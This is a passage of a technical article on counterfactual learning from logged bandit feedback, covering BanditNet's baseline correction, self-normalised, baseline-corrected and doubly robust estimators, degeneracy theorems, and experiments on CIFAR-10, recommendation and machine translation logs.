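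This can be an advantage over plain division. The policy discussed earlier gives the correct output for the first input with probability 0.4 and otherwise gives wrong outputs that are not in the log. Its self-normalised estimate is −2, the same as the correct policy's, although its true risk is −1.1. With λ = −1.5, it scores −0.5 and the correct policy scores −1.25, so raising the probability from 0.4 to 1 improves the score. Neither method helps with the other three inputs, whose correct outputs are not in the log.

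### Image recognition from logged guesses

In 2018, Joachims and colleagues tested BanditNet on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They trained ResNet-20, a standard image-recognition network, with the baseline-corrected objective instead of its usual one. A hand-coded logging policy chose one label per image and was wrong 49 per cent of the time. The log recorded a loss of 0 if the chosen label was right and 1 if it was wrong, but it did not include the right label after a mistake.

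They tried nine values of λ, from 0.65 to 1.05 in steps of 0.05, and selected one by its self-normalised estimate on the training log. They used no variance penalty because CIFAR-10 has no separate validation set for tuning it. They trained for 1,000 passes, well past convergence, so that a lucky stopping point could not explain the results.

The trained networks had test error rates between 13 and 8.2 per cent, depending on the size of the log. With enough logged feedback, the error rate matched that of the same network trained on the correct labels of all 50,000 images. This required more than 50,000 log entries, because a wrong guess rules out only one of the ten labels.

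On a log of 50,000 entries, Joachims and colleagues found that baselines from 0.8 to 1.0 worked well and that performance was worse outside that range. The self-normalised estimate on the training log was also best in roughly this range, which supports using it to choose λ when no correct labels are available. With λ = 0, the learned policy was worse than the logging policy, as expected with non-negative losses. λ = 1, the top of the useful range, turns the losses into −1 and 0, the scale that Swaminathan and Joachims recommended for POEM.

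The mean weight S rose from below 1 to above 1 as λ increased, in line with the proof. The estimated standard error of S was below 0.013 for every trained network, so the 95 per cent confidence interval around 1 was no wider than 0.974 to 1.026. Joachims and colleagues advise discarding a solution whose S falls outside this interval, because it may reflect propensity overfitting.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues reran the experiment with the same logging policy and a larger network, ResNet-18. Their version with lowered rewards, which corresponds to λ = 0.9, did slightly better than the original, probably because of small differences in implementation. But they argue that the test was easy, because in classification any baseline between 0 and 1 gives every loss the right sign.

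When losses vary more, one constant may not work for every input. Suppose one input has outputs with losses of −1 and −0.5, and another has outputs with losses of −2 and −1.5. To separate the better output from the worse one, λ must lie between −1 and −0.5 for the first input and between −2 and −1.5 for the second. With λ = −0.75, the learner would copy whichever output was logged for the second input. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore expect BanditNet to struggle outside classification, though they did not test it there. The signs of the shifted losses don't fully explain the CIFAR-10 results, because they are also correct at λ = 0.65, where performance was worse.

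### The baseline with the least variance

BanditNet finds its baseline by training a network for each candidate. Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, calculate one from the log instead. They add the baseline back after weighting, so that the result is an estimate of the risk:

$$\hat R_\beta(h) = \beta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i(\delta_i - \beta) = \hat R(h) - \beta\,\big(S(h) - 1\big)$$

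The last expression is the inverse propensity estimate with S − 1 as an additive control variate. It is unbiased for any policy and baseline chosen before seeing the log. The β at the front doesn't depend on the policy, so the gradient is the same as BanditNet's. A doubly robust estimator that predicts the same loss for every output also has this gradient. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the choice among these methods matters less for training than the choice of constant.

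The variance of the estimate is a quadratic function of β, with its minimum at

$$\beta^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, w\delta)}{\mathrm{Var}(w)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(w^2 - w)\,\delta\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[w^2 - w\big]}$$

In the two-output case with propensities of 0.8 and 0.2, the variance of a weight is 1 and the covariance is 0.6, so β* is 0.6. This is the constant that turned both unbalanced ten-entry estimates into the true risk of 1.80.

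As a training objective, the estimate with this baseline runs into the same obstacle as self-normalisation. The best β depends on the policy and is a ratio of averages over the log, so no small batch gives an unbiased gradient. For batch training, Gupta and colleagues derive a different baseline, which minimises the variance of the gradient:

$$\beta_{\text{grad}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla h\rVert^2\,\delta / h_0^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla h\rVert^2 / h_0^2\big]}$$

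This is a weighted average of the losses, in which an entry counts for more if its propensity is small or its probability is sensitive to the parameters. Joachims and colleagues wrote that they could not use the variance-minimising baseline from REINFORCE because they could not draw new outputs from the current policy. Here, though, the expectations are over the logging policy's outputs, so a batch from the log is enough to estimate them.

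Suppose that each input in the four-entry log has its own parameters and that training starts from uniform probabilities. All the entries then have the same propensity and gradient size, so $β_{\text{grad}}$ is the plain average loss, −1.25. The first step raises the probability of the correct output and lowers the probabilities of the three wrong ones.

Gupta and colleagues compared the methods on simulated recommendation logs with noisy rewards, using a linear model and averaging over 32 runs. When each step used the whole log, self-normalisation and the estimate with β* reached similar final performance, but the estimate with β* reached it faster. The plain inverse propensity estimate did worse than both. With batches of 1,024 entries, $β_{\text{grad}}$ produced better policies than BanditNet at every learning rate they tried, and its gradients varied less.

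The evaluation experiments used simulated logs of 100 to a million entries. The baseline-corrected estimate had the lowest mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) in every setting. It was about as accurate as self-normalisation when the logging policy was moderately good or bad, and clearly more accurate when the logging policy was strongly skewed towards good or bad outputs.

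The results from a real log are much less conclusive. On recommendation records from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, the mean relative errors and standard deviations were:

| Estimator | Mean relative error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity | 0.1277 | 0.0142 |
| Self-normalised | 0.1113 | 0.0372 |
| Doubly robust | 0.1144 | 0.0366 |
| Best constant baseline | 0.1078 | 0.0383 |

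The baseline-corrected estimate has the lowest error, but its lead over self-normalisation is less than a tenth of either standard deviation.

### When the best baseline is more accurate than division

The 2024 paper proves that β* gives the lowest mean squared error among unbiased estimates with a constant baseline. The proof leaves out the self-normalised estimate, which is biased. Jeunen and Gupta close this gap with a comparison for long logs. They start from the special baseline β = R, the true risk of the policy under evaluation. Writing D for the average of $w_i(δ_i - R)$ over the log, as in the analysis of the bias, they obtain

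$$\hat R_{SN} = \hat R_{\beta = R} + D\left(\frac{1}{S} - 1\right)$$

The last term, whose average is the bias, adds only an amount of order $1/n^2$ to the mean squared error, while the error itself is of order 1/n. In a long log, dividing by S is therefore almost the same as subtracting the policy's own risk as a baseline. That baseline belongs to the family over which β* is optimal, so

$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat R_{\beta^*}\big) \;\le\; \mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat R_{SN}\big) + O(n^{-2})$$

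Jeunen and Gupta also calculate the difference between the two large-sample variances exactly:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\big(R\,\mathrm{Var}(w) - \mathrm{Cov}(w, w\delta)\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(w)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{n}\,(R - \beta^*)^2$$

The gap is zero only if β* equals the policy's risk R or the weights don't vary. In the two-output case, R is 1.8 and β* is 0.6, so the gap is 1.44/n. The best baseline removes all the variance in this case, so the gap is the whole variance of the self-normalised estimate. For the correct policy in the setting of the four-entry log, every logged output with a positive weight has a loss of −2, so R and β* are both −2 and the best baseline has no advantage over division.

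The result extends to rankings when each position has its own baseline. At every position, the estimate is asymptotically at least as accurate as the self-normalised one. Choosing each baseline separately ignores the dependence between positions, so the sum of the estimates may not have the lowest possible variance.

The theorem assumes bounded rewards and weights, and treats β* as known. In practice one estimates β* from the same log as the risk, which introduces a bias of order 1/n, the same order as the bias from self-normalisation. Estimating the baseline and the risk on separate parts of the log removes this bias. Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalisation a stable and convenient default for very small logs. They suggest switching to the baseline once a modest amount of data is available, and expect the largest gains when the target and logging policies differ widely.

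The formula used to estimate β* also matters. For example, in the two-output case, where the losses are 3 and 1, a log might contain 23 As and one B. Replacing the expectations in $\mathbb{E}[(w^2 - w)δ]/\mathbb{E}[w^2 - w]$ with averages over this log gives a baseline of −45, because the denominator is close to zero, and an estimated risk of about −16. Dividing the sample covariance by the sample variance instead gives a baseline of 0.6 and an estimated risk of 1.80. The two formulas agree in expectation because the expected weight is 1, but they can differ greatly on a short log. The self-normalised estimate for this log is about 2.59, which is inaccurate but within the range of the losses.

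A fixed baseline can also put the estimate outside the range of the losses. In the four-entry log with β = −1.5, the correct policy's estimate is −1.5 − 1.25 = −2.75, although no loss is below −2. The copier's estimate is −1.5 + 2.5 = 1, although every loss is negative. The theorem applies to a policy fixed in advance, so it doesn't guarantee that training on the estimate will select a better policy.

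### Why a policy's own loss makes a poor training baseline

Jeunen and Gupta's result seems to conflict with an observation from the CIFAR-10 experiment. If division acts like subtracting a baseline equal to the policy's own risk, that baseline should also work well for training. Joachims and colleagues considered this baseline because it is common in reinforcement learning. They concluded that it was a poor choice, since the best learned policies had error rates between 0.083 and 0.130, far below the useful baseline range of 0.8 to 1.0.

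They don't explain why, but a standard result on minimising ratios suggests a reason. Dinkelbach proved in 1967 that minimising a ratio is equivalent to finding the zero of a related function, which *Accelerated Dinkelbach method* (2025) describes as a landmark in the field. In the form that *QUBO-Based Calibration for Regression Trees* (2026) uses, a number λ* is the smallest value of the ratio N/d if and only if the smallest value of N − λ*d is zero. This holds because, when d is positive, N/d ≥ λ* is equivalent to N − λ*d ≥ 0, and equality in one means equality in the other.

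For the self-normalised estimate, N is $\hat R$ and d is S, so N − λd is the objective that BanditNet minimises. If λ equals the lowest self-normalised estimate, the best policy has an objective value of zero. A policy that avoids the whole log has $\hat R$ = 0 and S = 0, so its value is zero for every λ. Dinkelbach's theorem excludes this policy by requiring d to be positive, but BanditNet's training objective does not. At this baseline, avoiding the log therefore ties with the best policy, as it does at λ = −2 in the four-entry log. At any lower baseline, avoiding the log gives a lower objective value than any policy with S > 0.

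On CIFAR-10, a policy with a self-normalised estimate of 0.1 and an S of 1 scores 0.1 − λ. With λ = 0.1 it scores 0 and has no advantage over a policy that avoids the logged actions, but with λ = 0.9 it scores −0.8. This may not be the full explanation, because a network flexible enough to fit the log perfectly would have a self-normalised estimate of 0 and would still score slightly better than avoiding those actions when λ = 0.1. The published results also don't establish the size of the effect, because the curve of test errors starts at λ = 0.65 and the only lower value with a reported outcome is 0.

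The two findings are compatible because they concern different uses of the baseline. In evaluation the policy is fixed, and subtracting its own risk only affects how much the estimate varies between logs. Training on the self-normalised estimate also subtracts the policy's own estimated risk, because the derivative with respect to an importance weight is proportional to $δ_i - \hat R_{SN}$, but this baseline changes as the policy does. A network that starts by guessing uniformly among ten labels has an expected loss of 0.9, in the middle of BanditNet's useful range. The baseline falls towards 0.1 only as the network learns, so fixing λ at 0.1 from the start gives an untrained network a baseline that suits a trained one.

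Dinkelbach's algorithm for minimising ratios updates the baseline in a similar way. It finds the best policy for the current λ, resets λ to that policy's ratio, and repeats until the lowest score is zero. Starting from λ = 0 on the four-entry log, it first finds the copier and resets λ to −1.25. It then finds the correct policy and resets λ to −2, where the lowest score is zero, so it stops. The algorithm converges superlinearly, a result that *Global Optimization of Mixed-Integer Bound-Constrained Quadratic Fractional Problems* (2026) credits to Schaible. However, it requires the best policy at each λ, which gradient training of a neural network does not guarantee.

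## What can still be exploited, and what a model of the reward adds

Dividing by S removes the gain from raising all the weights together, but it also removes any cost of lowering them together. If every weight changes by the same factor c, the factor cancels:

$$\frac{\sum_i \delta_i\,c\,w_i}{\sum_i c\,w_i} = \frac{\sum_i \delta_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Any policy h can be mixed with a second policy g that gives the logged outputs no probability. If the mixture follows h with probability c and g the rest of the time, its weights are $c\,w_i$, where $w_i$ are the weights of h. Its self-normalised estimate is therefore the same as that of h for every c above 0, however bad g is. But its true risk is $cR(h) + (1-c)R(g)$, which approaches the risk of g as c shrinks.

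In the four-entry log, a policy might give the correct output for the first input with probability 0.01 and otherwise give wrong outputs that are not in the log. Its self-normalised estimate is −2, the best possible. Its true risk on these inputs is −1.0025, which is worse than the logging policy's −1.1. Many other policies have the same estimate:

| Policy | Weights | S | Self-normalised estimate | True risk |
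|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output every time | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5 | −2 | −2 |
| Correct for the first input, wrong and unlogged for the rest | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5 | −2 | −1.25 |
| Correct for the first input with probability 0.4, otherwise wrong and unlogged | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | −2 | −1.1 |
| The same with probability 0.01 | 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.025 | −2 | −1.0025 |

The problem with the last policy shows in its mean weight, S. An S of 0.025 means that the policy gives the logged outputs an average probability of 0.0025, so the estimate covers only 0.25 per cent of its behaviour. In a log of four entries this is weak evidence, because a rule fixed in advance has an S of 0 in about 66 per cent of such logs. In a log of 400 entries with 40 correct outputs, a policy of the same kind would have an S of 0.01, which is more than six standard deviations below 1.

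The first two policies have the same weights on every entry, so no formula that uses only the logged losses and the weights, including S, can distinguish them.

### The second degeneracy theorem

Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, prove two theorems about how these estimators fail in training. The first is that, if all rewards are positive, the copier maximises the inverse propensity estimate by giving every logged output a probability of 1. The second is that the self-normalised estimate reaches its maximum when at least one of the best-scoring logged outputs keeps some probability, however little, and all lower-scoring logged outputs have none.

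A short proof uses the fact that the estimate is a weighted average. In terms of losses, let $δ_{\min}$ be the lowest loss in the log and $s_i$ the share of entry i in the total weight. The shares sum to 1, so

$$\hat R_{SN} - \delta_{\min} = \sum_i s_i\,(\delta_i - \delta_{\min}) \;\ge\; 0$$

No term is negative, so the sum is zero only if every entry with a loss above $δ_{\min}$ has a share of zero. At least one best-scoring output must keep some probability, or the shares are undefined. Lawrence and colleagues assume that the highest reward is positive, but this argument works for rewards of any sign.

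They object that an output scoring almost as well as the best one should not get a probability of zero. If users rate outputs on a fine scale, a single entry may have the top score, and the estimate is then best when the policy avoids every other logged output. The estimate also compares outputs across inputs. Suppose the second input in the four-entry log is a hard one, where the logged output, with a loss of −1, is the best available and every other output has a loss of 0. The self-normalised estimate would still improve if the policy avoided that output, because the first input has an entry with a loss of −2.

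### Early stopping and limits on S

Gradient training approaches this state gradually, so Lawrence and colleagues suggest stopping when performance on a validation set stops improving. This can help if the validation data contain some of the outputs that have gained probability, because their losses then count. But early stopping doesn't control where the probability taken from logged outputs goes. Lawrence and colleagues point out that it may go to worse outputs, which would make the new system worse than the old one.

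Limiting S is another partial remedy. BanditNet, for example, discards solutions whose S is too far from 1. In the four-entry log, any policy with a self-normalised estimate of −2 and an S of at least 1 must give the first input's correct output a probability of at least 0.4. Its true risk is then −1.1 or lower. It therefore can't be worse than the logging policy, but it may be no better, as the third policy in the table shows. An upper limit close to 1 would also rule out the correct policy, whose S happens to be 2.5 on this log.

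### The doubly robust estimator

To score outputs that are missing from the log, one needs some prediction of their losses. Let $\hat δ(x,y)$ be the prediction of a model trained on logged data. The direct method takes these predictions at face value and averages them over the outputs that the target policy would give:

$$\hat R_{DM}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_y h(y \mid x_i)\,\hat\delta(x_i,y)$$

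The doubly robust estimator adds a correction from the logged losses:

$$\hat R_{DR}(h) = \hat R_{DM}(h) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,\big(\delta_i - \hat\delta(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

The first term covers every output the policy might give, including those not in the log. The second reweights the model's errors on the logged outputs. The full estimate is the inverse propensity estimate if the model predicts 0 for everything, and the estimate with a baseline if it predicts some other constant. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applied the technique to bandit feedback. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) trace its origins to statistical work from 1976.

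The name refers to the fact that the estimate is unbiased if either the model or the propensities are correct. Let Δ be the model's error for an output and ϱ the true propensity divided by the recorded one. Subtracting the true risk from the expected estimate leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R_{DR}(h)\big] - R(h) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y h(y \mid x)\,\Delta(x,y)\,\big(1 - \varrho(x,y)\big)$$

The bias vanishes if the model error Δ is 0 or ϱ is 1 throughout. If both are slightly off from these values, the errors multiply, so a Δ of 0.1 and a ϱ of 0.9 give a bias of only 0.01. The variance is also usually lower than with inverse propensity weighting, because the large weights multiply the model's errors instead of the full losses.

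Dudík and colleagues assume that the reward model does not depend on the log entries used for the correction. Splitting the log in two can ensure this. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that the target policy must also not depend on those entries. Training the policy on the estimate breaks the second condition, as it does for the inverse propensity estimate.

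### Errors on outputs nobody logged

With a reward model, what a learner gains by moving probability away from the logged outputs depends on where that probability goes. The doubly robust estimate rises if it goes to outputs with high predicted rewards and falls if it goes to outputs with low ones, whereas the self-normalised estimate is the same either way. Lawrence and colleagues therefore regard the reward model as a solution to the degeneracy, and in their translation experiments it improved quality more than self-normalisation alone.

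The solution depends on the predictions. For the four-entry log, suppose one model predicts every loss correctly. A second, flawed model also fits all four logged losses exactly, but on each of the last three inputs it predicts −1.5 for the correct output, whose true loss is −2, and −1.8 for one unlogged wrong output, whose true loss is −1.

| Policy | Self-normalised | Doubly robust, accurate model | Doubly robust, flawed model | True risk |
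|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output every time | −2 | −2 | −1.625 | −2 |
| Correct for the first input, overrated output for the rest | −2 | −1.25 | −1.85 | −1.25 |
| Correct for the first input with probability 0.01, otherwise other wrong, unlogged outputs | −2 | −1.0025 | −1.0025 | −1.0025 |
| Copy every logged output | −1.25 | −1.25 | −1.25 | −1.25 |

Even the flawed model gives the third policy a poor score. But it also makes the overrated outputs look better than the correct ones, so a learner that minimises the estimate will choose them.

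The correction term doesn't help here because none of the overrated outputs is in the log. If the logging policy had drawn one, its entry would have a weight of 10 and a model error of 0.8, which would add 2 to the second policy's estimate. Each of the three has a one in ten chance of appearing, so the correction averages 0.6 over all possible logs, which is the difference between −1.85 and −1.25. But in about 73 per cent of logs, none of them appears and the learner gets no correction.

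Such mistakes are to be expected. Dudík and colleagues explain that the model is usually fitted without knowledge of the target policy, so it may be accurate on outputs the policy never gives and inaccurate on those it prefers. In the simulations of *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (2022), the direct method's bias grew as the target policy moved further from the logging policy. With a reward model, the learner can no longer gain by scaling the weights, but it can gain by choosing outputs whose losses the model underestimates.

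### Action-stability

Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue that with very flexible models, predicting rewards is still better than training the policy directly. What they call value-based methods fit a model to the logged rewards and then choose the output with the highest predicted reward. Policy-based methods adjust the policy's probabilities to improve a weighted estimate such as IPS. In their analysis, only the value-based objectives are action-stable, which means that the same predictions are optimal whichever output was logged.

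Let $z_y$ be the log entry that would result if the logging policy drew output y in a given context, and let $\ell$ be the training loss for one entry. The objective is action-stable in that context if a single list of predictions q*, with one number for each output, satisfies

$$\ell\big(z_y,\, q^*(y)\big) = \min_u\, \ell(z_y, u) \quad \text{for every output } y$$

A value-based method minimises the squared error $(q(y) - r(y))^2$, which is smallest for all outputs at once when every prediction equals its reward. In a policy-based objective, the best probability for a logged output is 1 if its loss is negative and 0 if its loss is positive. Because probabilities sum to 1, two outputs with negative losses cannot both have probability 1, and if all the losses are positive, the outputs cannot all have probability 0. The objective is therefore stable only if exactly one output has a negative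 loss, as with a baseline of −1.5 in the four-entry example.

For value-based learning, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the chosen policy $\hat h$ falls short of the best policy h*. If $\bar r$ is the true expected reward, $\hat r$ the prediction and τ the smallest propensity of any output, then

$$V(h^*) - V(\hat h) \;\le\; \frac{2}{\sqrt\tau}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar r - \hat r)^2\big]}$$

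with the expectation taken over contexts and the logging policy's outputs. The proof has two steps. A policy that picks the highest prediction can lose no more than the prediction error on its own choice plus the error on the best choice. And the mean squared error over any policy's choices is at most 1/τ times the mean squared error over the logging policy's choices. Any guarantee for regression with large models therefore carries over to the policy. More even logging raises τ and tightens this limit, whereas in their result for policy-based learning it raised the minimum loss.

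The comparison is less one-sided for small model classes. There, policy-based learning comes close to the best policy in the class, even if no policy in the class is very good. The guarantee for value-based learning has a better dependence on τ, but it includes an extra error term unless the class contains the true reward function.

### Tests with very flexible models

Brandfonbrener and colleagues first used a synthetic problem with two outputs. Each context was a list of ten random numbers, and each output's reward was a linear function of the context plus a little noise. The logging policy chose each output with equal probability. They trained networks with 512 hidden units on logs of 100 entries and tested them on 500 new contexts.

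To test stability, they kept the contexts and rewards fixed, redrew the logged outputs 20 times, and trained a new network on each version. The probabilities from the policy-based networks varied widely across versions, while those from the value-based networks changed little. They then drew 50 independent datasets and compared each method with a policy trained on the rewards of both outputs. Value-based learning performed essentially as well as this policy despite seeing only one reward per context, but policy-based learning performed substantially worse. During training, the policy-based method's estimated value rose far above the highest value any policy could achieve.

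Their CIFAR-10 experiment with raised and lowered rewards used 45,000 training images and also included a value-based network that predicted a reward for each of the ten labels. This network did best on the log from a uniformly random policy. On the log from BanditNet's hand-coded policy, only policy-based learning with lowered rewards did about as well as the network.

In this setting, the doubly robust estimator reduces to the direct method when the reward model is flexible enough to fit every logged reward, because the model then has no errors on the logged outputs and the correction is zero. Training the model on one part of the log and the policy on another avoids this, but the objective can then become unstable, even if the model's predictions equal the true expected rewards.

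Even a perfect reward model does not prevent loss overfitting, as an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues shows. The logging policy chooses between two outputs by a fair coin toss. Output 1 always has a reward of 0, while output 2 has a reward of 1 or −2 with equal probability, so its expected reward is −0.5 and output 1 is better. If the logging policy draws output 2 and the reward is 1, a target policy that gives output 2 a probability of p has a doubly robust value of −0.5p + 2p(1 + 0.5) = 2.5p, and a fully flexible learner sets p to 1. If the logging policy draws output 1, the value is −0.5p and the learner sets p to 0. The learner therefore makes the wrong choice in a quarter of contexts, because the importance weight of 2 magnifies a lucky reward.

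They caution that policy-based learning may do better outside the conditions they studied, for example when the logging policy never tries some outputs, the outputs are continuous, or the model class is small and does not contain the true reward function.

### The case for training the policy directly

The main argument for policy-based learning is that a more accurate reward model doesn't always give a better policy. A model can reduce its average error by improving on outputs the policy would never choose while getting worse on those it would choose. *BLOB* (2020), which proposes a value-based recommender system, acknowledges that policy-based methods can concentrate a model's capacity on the decisions that matter most. It also lists as a drawback of many such methods that the learned policy departs from the logging policy's preferred choice only when there is considerable evidence.

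In *Boosted Off-Policy Learning*, London, Lu and colleagues (2022) tested the argument with boosted decision trees, which build a model by adding many small trees one after another. They compared trees trained to predict rewards with trees trained to maximise an inverse propensity estimate, so only the objective differed. They also compared BanditNet with a neural network that predicted rewards. All the logs were simulated from labelled datasets, and the table shows the average test reward over ten trials.

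| | Covertype | Fashion-MNIST | Scene | TMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.491 | 0.471 | 0.432 | 0.319 |
| Trees predicting rewards (XGBoost) | 0.947 | 0.874 | 0.685 | 0.774 |
| Trees trained as a policy | 0.950 | 0.889 | 0.778 | 0.736 |
| Neural network predicting rewards | 0.888 | 0.895 | 0.764 | 0.779 |
| Neural network trained as a policy (BanditNet) | 0.857 | 0.892 | 0.779 | 0.760 |

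With trees, direct policy training was better on three of the four datasets, most clearly on Scene. With neural networks, reward prediction was better on Covertype and TMC, and the confidence intervals overlapped on the other two. The neural network results fit the analysis of action-stability, but the tree results show that reward prediction isn't always the better choice for a flexible model. Unlike the reward-prediction methods, the policy-based trees needed shifted rewards to prevent propensity overfitting, and London and colleagues found this adjustment critically important.

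London and colleagues attribute the result on Scene to a badly biased reward model. The model predicted an average reward of 0.513 for the policy that chose the actions with the highest predicted reward, but that policy earned 0.685. It predicted 0.497 for the directly trained policy, which earned 0.778. Anyone choosing between the two by the model's predictions would have picked the worse one. On TMC, the predictions were much closer to the true rewards and ranked the two policies correctly. The researchers note that it is hard to know in advance how biased a reward model will be.

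Aouali and Sakhi (2025), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, argue that difficult optimisation is often a bigger obstacle than inaccurate estimates. They prove that weighted estimates such as IPS can have plateaus on which gradient training stays for a number of steps proportional to the number of outputs. The number of poor local optima can grow exponentially. They recommend maximising a weighted log-likelihood instead:

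$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g(r_i, p_i)\,\log h(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here g is a positive weight that depends on the reward and the propensity, for example the reward divided by the larger of the propensity and a fixed minimum. For exponential policies like POEM's, this objective has no local optima other than the global one.

On three recommendation datasets with 60,000, 200,000 and a million possible items, the log-likelihood objectives produced better policies than every estimator-based method in the comparison, including the doubly robust one. They also kept working when Aouali and Sakhi changed the batch size or the learning-rate schedule, while some of the other methods collapsed under these changes. But the same objectives were so inaccurate as estimates of a policy's value that their errors would not fit on the chart with the others, so they are no use for choosing between finished policies.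 *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026), a thesis that includes this work, adds that the advantage of the log-likelihood objectives grows with the number of outputs.

These results favour one way of training a policy directly over another, but they do not include a purely value-based method, so they do not settle whether predicting rewards would work better. The logarithm also does not prevent a policy from copying the log. In the four-entry log, with rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 1 and the reward as the weight, a fully flexible policy maximises the objective by giving every logged output a probability of 1. A long log with repeated inputs gives a better result, because the best policy then gives each output a probability proportional to its reward times its propensity. This is 2/11, or about 0.18, for the correct output and 1/11 for each wrong one. Sampling from that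 policy has a true risk of only about −1.18, but choosing its most probable output always gives the correct answer.

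## Machine translation and semantic parsing from logged feedback

A translation service could collect a log with useful propensities by sampling each translation from its model's distribution. Commercial services avoid this because some users would get a worse translation than the best the system can offer. They also avoid learning online, as Lawrence and colleagues note, because updating the system after each piece of feedback adds delay and leaves no chance to test an update before users see it. A typical log therefore holds only the model's most probable translation of each sentence and some user feedback on it, such as a star rating. This practice, called deterministic logging, covers a tiny part of the possible outputs. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, calculate that a vocabulary of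 30,000 words and a length of 100 words allow 30,000¹⁰⁰ outputs for a single input.

### When every propensity is 1

A system that always gives its most probable output gives it with probability 1, even if the model assigns that output a probability of only 0.2. With rewards r, the inverse propensity estimate becomes

$$\hat V(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,h(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, call this objective deterministic propensity matching. Dividing by the propensity normally corrects for how often the logging policy chooses each output, but here the logged translation has a propensity of 1, so the division has no effect. Every other translation has a propensity of zero, so its reward is never observed, however long the log is. Lawrence et al. acknowledge earlier proofs that learning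 from a log is impossible unless the logging policy explores enough.

The mean weight S is also no longer useful as a check. It is now the average probability that the target policy gives to the logged outputs, so it can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 only if the policy gives every logged output probability 1.

The first degeneracy theorem of Lawrence and colleagues also holds for this objective. Under this theorem, copying the whole log maximises the estimate when all rewards are positive. Raising a logged output's probability from $h_i < 1$ to 1 adds $r_i(1 - h_i)/n$ to the estimate, which is positive. On a scale from 0 to 1, a translation with a reward of 0.01 therefore also gains probability, only more slowly than a perfect one. An output with a reward of 0 adds nothing whatever its probability, so, as Kreutzer and colleagues point out, the objective ignores the worst outputs instead of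 discouraging them.

A deterministic translation system gives a repeated sentence the same translation every time, so a single policy can match every entry in its log, however long the log becomes. In a stochastic log, the same input can appear with different outputs, which limits how much of the log a policy can copy.

Suppose the four-entry log came from a deterministic system, with rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 1:

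| Policy | Weights | S | Reward times probability | Self-normalised | True value on these inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy every logged output | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Give the correct output every time | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Choose at random | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| Avoid every logged output | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 1 to 1.75 |

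The copier now behaves exactly as the logging system did, so its estimate of 1.25 is correct. The other estimates are too low because they give every unlogged output a value of zero. The objective overestimated the copier under stochastic logging, whereas here it underestimates the alternatives. In both cases the copier scores highest, so a learner that maximises the objective reproduces the old system on the logged inputs.

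Dividing by S ranks the correct policy first again. A propensity that all entries share cancels from the ratio, so these self-normalised values are the same as with propensities of 0.1. But the proof that self-normalised estimates converge to the true value requires a logging policy that gives every output some probability. The learner can also still get a high estimate by avoiding every logged output except the best-scoring ones.

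### Translation with simulated ratings

In their 2017 experiments, Lawrence and colleagues tested whether learning could work despite these problems by adapting two translation systems to new kinds of text. They trained a German-to-English system on parliamentary proceedings, web pages and news commentary, then adapted it to transcribed TED talks. They adapted a French-to-English system from parliamentary proceedings to news. Both were phrase-based systems, an older type that assembles a translation from short word sequences, and both used exponential policies like POEM's.

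Each original system translated the training sentences of the new domain, about 122,000 for TED and 30,000 for news, to create the log. Lawrence and colleagues simulated user ratings with BLEU, a score for how closely a translation's word sequences match those of a human reference. Training started from the logging system's parameters. To keep the normaliser reliable, they used batches of 10,000 or 30,000 sentences, which is feasible for a linear model.

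They compared self-normalisation alone with two versions that added a reward model, a doubly robust approach. The first used the model's predictions as they were. The second multiplied them by a constant chosen to minimise variance:

$$\hat c = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, \hat r)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)}$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward. They repeated the experiment with stochastic logs, in which the original system sampled its translations. The table gives BLEU on the TED test set.

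| | Deterministic log | Stochastic log |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 22.76 | 22.76 |
| Self-normalisation | +0.67 | +0.58 |
| Reward model added | +1.41 | +2.04 |
| Scale of the reward model tuned | +2.02 | +2.09 |
| System tuned on reference translations | 25.58 | 25.58 |

With a deterministic log, the best method closed about 70 per cent of the gap between the original system and the one tuned on references. The gains on news were smaller, at 0.94, 1.05 and 1.13 over a baseline of 25.27. Tuning the scale made little difference on news because the tuned constant never rose above 1.14, whereas it averaged 1.35 on TED.

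The reward model behind these gains was a crude random forest of ten decision trees. On TED, its predictions for individual sentences were wrong by about 15 BLEU points on average, but its average prediction was within 0.67 points of the average reward.

Results from deterministic and stochastic logging differed significantly only for the untuned reward model on TED. Lawrence and colleagues conclude that deterministic logging is acceptable. Their evidence supports this for training in a favourable setting, where the simulated ratings had no noise and they chose the stopping point, batch size and learning rate using reference translations.

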